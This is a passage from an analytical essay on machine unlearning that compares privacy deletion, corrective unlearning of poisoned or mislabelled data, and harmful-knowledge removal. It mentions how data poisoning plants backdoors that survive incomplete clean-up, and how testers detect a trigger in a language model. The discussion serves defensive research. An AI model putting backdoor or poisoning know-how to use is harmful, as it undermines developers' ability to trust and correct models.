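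Triantafillou and colleagues say in a footnote that the aims could coincide in one other way, if deleting *S* destroyed the whole pattern, but that this will not happen in practice. Poisoning may come close to an exception. If the developer has found enough of the poison that the rest can no longer sustain the attack, a model retrained without the found examples will behave much as if it had never seen any poison, even if its parameters differ slightly.

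They group corrective unlearning with the removal of dangerous knowledge because in both cases the developer has only a sample of the data and wants unlearning to affect more than that sample. On their reading, the methods in the 2024 benchmark failed on incomplete lists because researchers had designed them for untraining. The grouping also explains why membership inference on the forget set is the wrong test for both tasks, since a model can pass it while an attacker can still detect other training examples of the same kind. Developers in both fields also have to decide when to extend the list and when to rely on a method to generalise from a short one.

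One objection Triantafillou and colleagues answer is that the field already distinguishes data unlearning from concept unlearning. They reply that nobody has defined these terms precisely, and that it is unclear whether they describe an unlearning algorithm's input or its result. An algorithm given one photograph may change nothing, remove that photograph's influence, or remove a whole concept, and "data unlearning" could describe all three.

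The other objection is that researchers need only state their own problem clearly. It is reasonable to reply that common definitions would speed up research, but researchers don't seem close to agreeing on them. The two 2026 proposals give "unlearning" nearly opposite meanings. Yoon and colleagues reserve the word for matching a model retrained without the listed examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues want to call "untraining". Yoon and colleagues would accept "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as a compromise if each term had its own standard of evidence.

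The definition of unlearning also requires *S*<sup>full</sup> to exist. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that it may not exist for general capabilities, such as an image model's ability to detect edges, and exclude those. It may often not exist for dangerous knowledge either, because the ability to guide a person through a difficult synthesis draws on ordinary chemistry, reading comprehension and much else. Triantafillou and colleagues also note that the forget sets used with language models may never have been in the training data, so the definition would need broadening to cover them.

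### Where correction and harmful knowledge part

Even where *S*<sup>full</sup> exists, manipulated data is usually wrong, whereas hazardous data is usually true. In Witches' Brew, however, the labels are correct and the fault is a pattern hidden in the image. A recipe for a poison may also be false, but then a developer worried about safety has little reason to remove it.

A model's ability to generalise helps with correction but makes harmful knowledge harder to remove, because the rest of the training data tends to agree with what is true. Once a developer has broken the link between a yellow square and "speed limit", the model gets the right answer from what it learned about ordinary stop signs. When a developer removes a true fact about a pathogen, a capable model may work it out again from the related facts that remain.

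The two tasks also need opposite changes in accuracy. A good repair of the stop-sign classifier raises accuracy on the affected domain, while RMU counted as a success because it lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions. Random answers throughout the target area would be a nearly ideal unlearning result on WMDP but would ruin the classifier's repair.

A developer repairing a model and one removing hazardous knowledge may both want something better than the reference model, *A(D∖S*<sup>full</sup>*)*, but a definition that demands indistinguishability from it counts any such improvement as an error. Triantafillou and colleagues could reply that one definition covers both cases, because the reference model never saw *S*<sup>full</sup> and is therefore good at stop signs and bad at virology. Matching it does move performance in the right direction in both cases, but not necessarily far enough. If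 half the cat photographs carry the label "dog", a model trained without them has only half the cat photographs to learn from, and one trained on corrected labels would probably recognize cats better. The graph method Cognac was evaluated against a model trained on corrected labels. A developer removing hazardous knowledge would welcome a model that does worse than the reference model on hazardous questions, because the reference model may still deduce some of the answers.

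Testers can also check a corrected model's outputs against right answers. For example, a person can see that a photograph shows a stop sign and check whether the model labels it as one. A language model may have many acceptable outputs, but testers can still check for a backdoor by comparing its answers to the same prompt with and without the trigger.

There is no such answer key for how a model should behave after knowledge is removed. Asked about a virus covered by the removal, the model might refuse, guess or produce gibberish, and a multiple-choice score hardly distinguishes these responses. The closest substitute is the set of filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, which show how a model behaves when its training data contained very little about the subject. But a retrained model may make up a plausible answer when it lacks the evidence for a true one, as Yoon and colleagues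 acknowledge, whereas many developers would prefer a refusal.

The three tasks differ in whether a definite set of examples causes the unwanted effect and whether the developer has all of that set. For privacy, both are normally true. For correction, the set is definite, since somebody either did or didn't tamper with each image, but the developer has only part of it. For harmful knowledge, the set often has no agreed boundary, so the developer can't know how much is missing. Barez and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues focus mainly on whether a definite set exists, which places correction closer to privacy. Triantafillou and colleagues focus on whether the developer has all of it, which places correction closer to harmful knowledge. Correction does resemble each of the other tasks, but not closely enough to justify merging them.

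| | Privacy unlearning | Corrective unlearning | Harmful-knowledge removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who specifies the forget set | The person who asks for deletion | The developer, from inspections, monitoring or tip-offs | The developer and subject experts, following a policy on what is dangerous |
| Is it complete? | Yes, by assumption | No, and the developer doesn't know α | No, and the full set may have no clear boundary |
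| Is the data false? | Usually not | Usually | Usually not |
| Ideal model | One retrained on the retain set | One trained without any manipulated data, or with all of it corrected | Disputed: one that never studied the subject, or one that cannot help with it |
| Measure of success | Closeness to the retrained model, often tested by membership inference | Corrected accuracy and retain accuracy | Low scores on the subject, normal scores elsewhere, and resistance to attempts at recovery |
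| Typical failure | A trace of the examples remains, or overshooting reveals the deletion | The missed examples keep the fault alive | The knowledge comes back, or harmless knowledge nearby goes too |

### Mislabelled data with a complete list

Suppose an annotation company discovers that a faulty script swapped the labels on 2,500 cat images and 2,500 dog images, and hands over a complete list. The purpose of removing them is correction, but the case resembles a deletion request because every affected image is known (α = 1) and retraining without those images removes the false labels. Triantafillou and colleagues classify the case of known mislabelled data as untraining, and it would also count as unlearning under the definition that Yoon and colleagues defend.

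That classification identifies an adequate reference model, but closeness to that model, the privacy measure, is still a poor measure of correction. Suppose a retrained model recognises 80% of the listed cats as cats, one unlearning method also reaches 80%, and another reaches 90%. The first method matches retraining more closely, but the developer would prefer the second. The second would also score higher in the experiments in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, which test the model on the corrupted examples against the clean labels at every level of identification, from 10% of the corrupted data to 100%. Retraining is a sound repair when the list is complete, but how to score the result still depends on the purpose of unlearning.

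The developer in this example could also swap the labels back and train on the corrected images, but Goel and colleagues do not count this as corrective unlearning.

### A copyrighted character

Suppose a film studio asks the developer of an image generator to remove a cartoon mouse. As with privacy, the request comes from an outsider and there is nothing wrong with the data. But the studio can list only its own pictures, and deleting those may not remove the character. The image generator CommonCanvas drew a recognisable Mickey Mouse without training on unlicensed copies of a studio's pictures. This makes the request look more like the removal of harmful knowledge.

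Triantafillou and colleagues class the removal of specified copyrighted text, such as sentences from the Harry Potter books, as untraining, and the removal of an artistic style as unlearning. Removing a character, such as a cartoon mouse, could be either. If the studio wants only its own pictures out of the model, untraining is enough, though the model may still be able to draw the mouse. If the studio wants the model to lose that ability, the data to remove, *S*<sup>full</sup>, includes holiday photographs in which the mouse appears, so the target is a model trained without pictures that the developer had a licence to use. Yoon and colleagues would say that a properly unlearned model should still be able to draw the mouse if the authorised data contains it, and that anyone who wants more is asking for a policy on outputs.

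American copyright law matches neither target exactly. Cooper, Bogen and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that the law protects a particular expression and not the idea behind it, that common tests for whether two works are "substantially similar" are subjective, and that a parody may be lawful. A model that could never draw a copyrighted cartoon mouse could not draw a parody of it either, and might also lose the ability to draw other cartoon mice.

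Cooper and colleagues also warn against using a retrained model as evidence in court. A developer might retrain without the studio's pictures, show that the new model still draws the mouse, and argue that the pictures were not the cause. They call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because other copies and derivative works may remain in the training data. The same gap between *D∖S* and *D∖S*<sup>full</sup> explains why a backdoor remains after an incomplete clean-up.

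The studio's request combines two requests, one to delete certain copies and one to stop certain outputs. The developer has to find out which the studio wants before choosing a method or a test.

### Whether correction is only a new name

One could object that corrective unlearning merely renames two older fields, backdoor defence and learning from noisy labels. Goel and colleagues took both of their tests from earlier work and say their paper proposes "neither new methods, nor new evaluations".

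They answer that the older approaches leave gaps. Robust training has to be in place before the model learns from the bad data, and making a model less sensitive to rare examples can reduce its accuracy and fairness. Detection finds bad data but leaves the developer with a damaged model that is expensive to replace. Poisoning defences suit a known type of manipulation, but the developer doesn't know the type in advance, so a corrective method should work across types.

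The last point depends on how much the found examples reveal about the type of fault. A developer who sees 400 photographs with a yellow square and the same wrong label can recognise a backdoor and use a defence designed for it. The type stays unknown if the trigger is invisible, if several faults occur together, or if nobody looks at the flagged images. Whoever designs the method doesn't know the type either. A company that maintains many models might well prefer one repair procedure to a set of defences and a new diagnosis each time.

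The results so far partly support the sceptic. None of the five methods in the 2024 benchmark repaired both backdoors and swapped labels from a short list of corrupted examples. Potion improved on backdoors, but its developers did not test it on swapped labels, so it is effectively a backdoor defence. REM is better evidence for a general method because it did well on random label errors, swapped labels and backdoors, though only in image classifiers.

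The objection has less force against the change in how unlearning is evaluated. Security researchers already knew that a small number of poisoned images can sustain a backdoor, and Goel and colleagues cite the original BadNet paper for this. But most unlearning research still treated retraining on the retain set as the best possible result. A developer who followed it could have fully retrained the model and reproduced the same backdoor from poisoned images left in the retain set.
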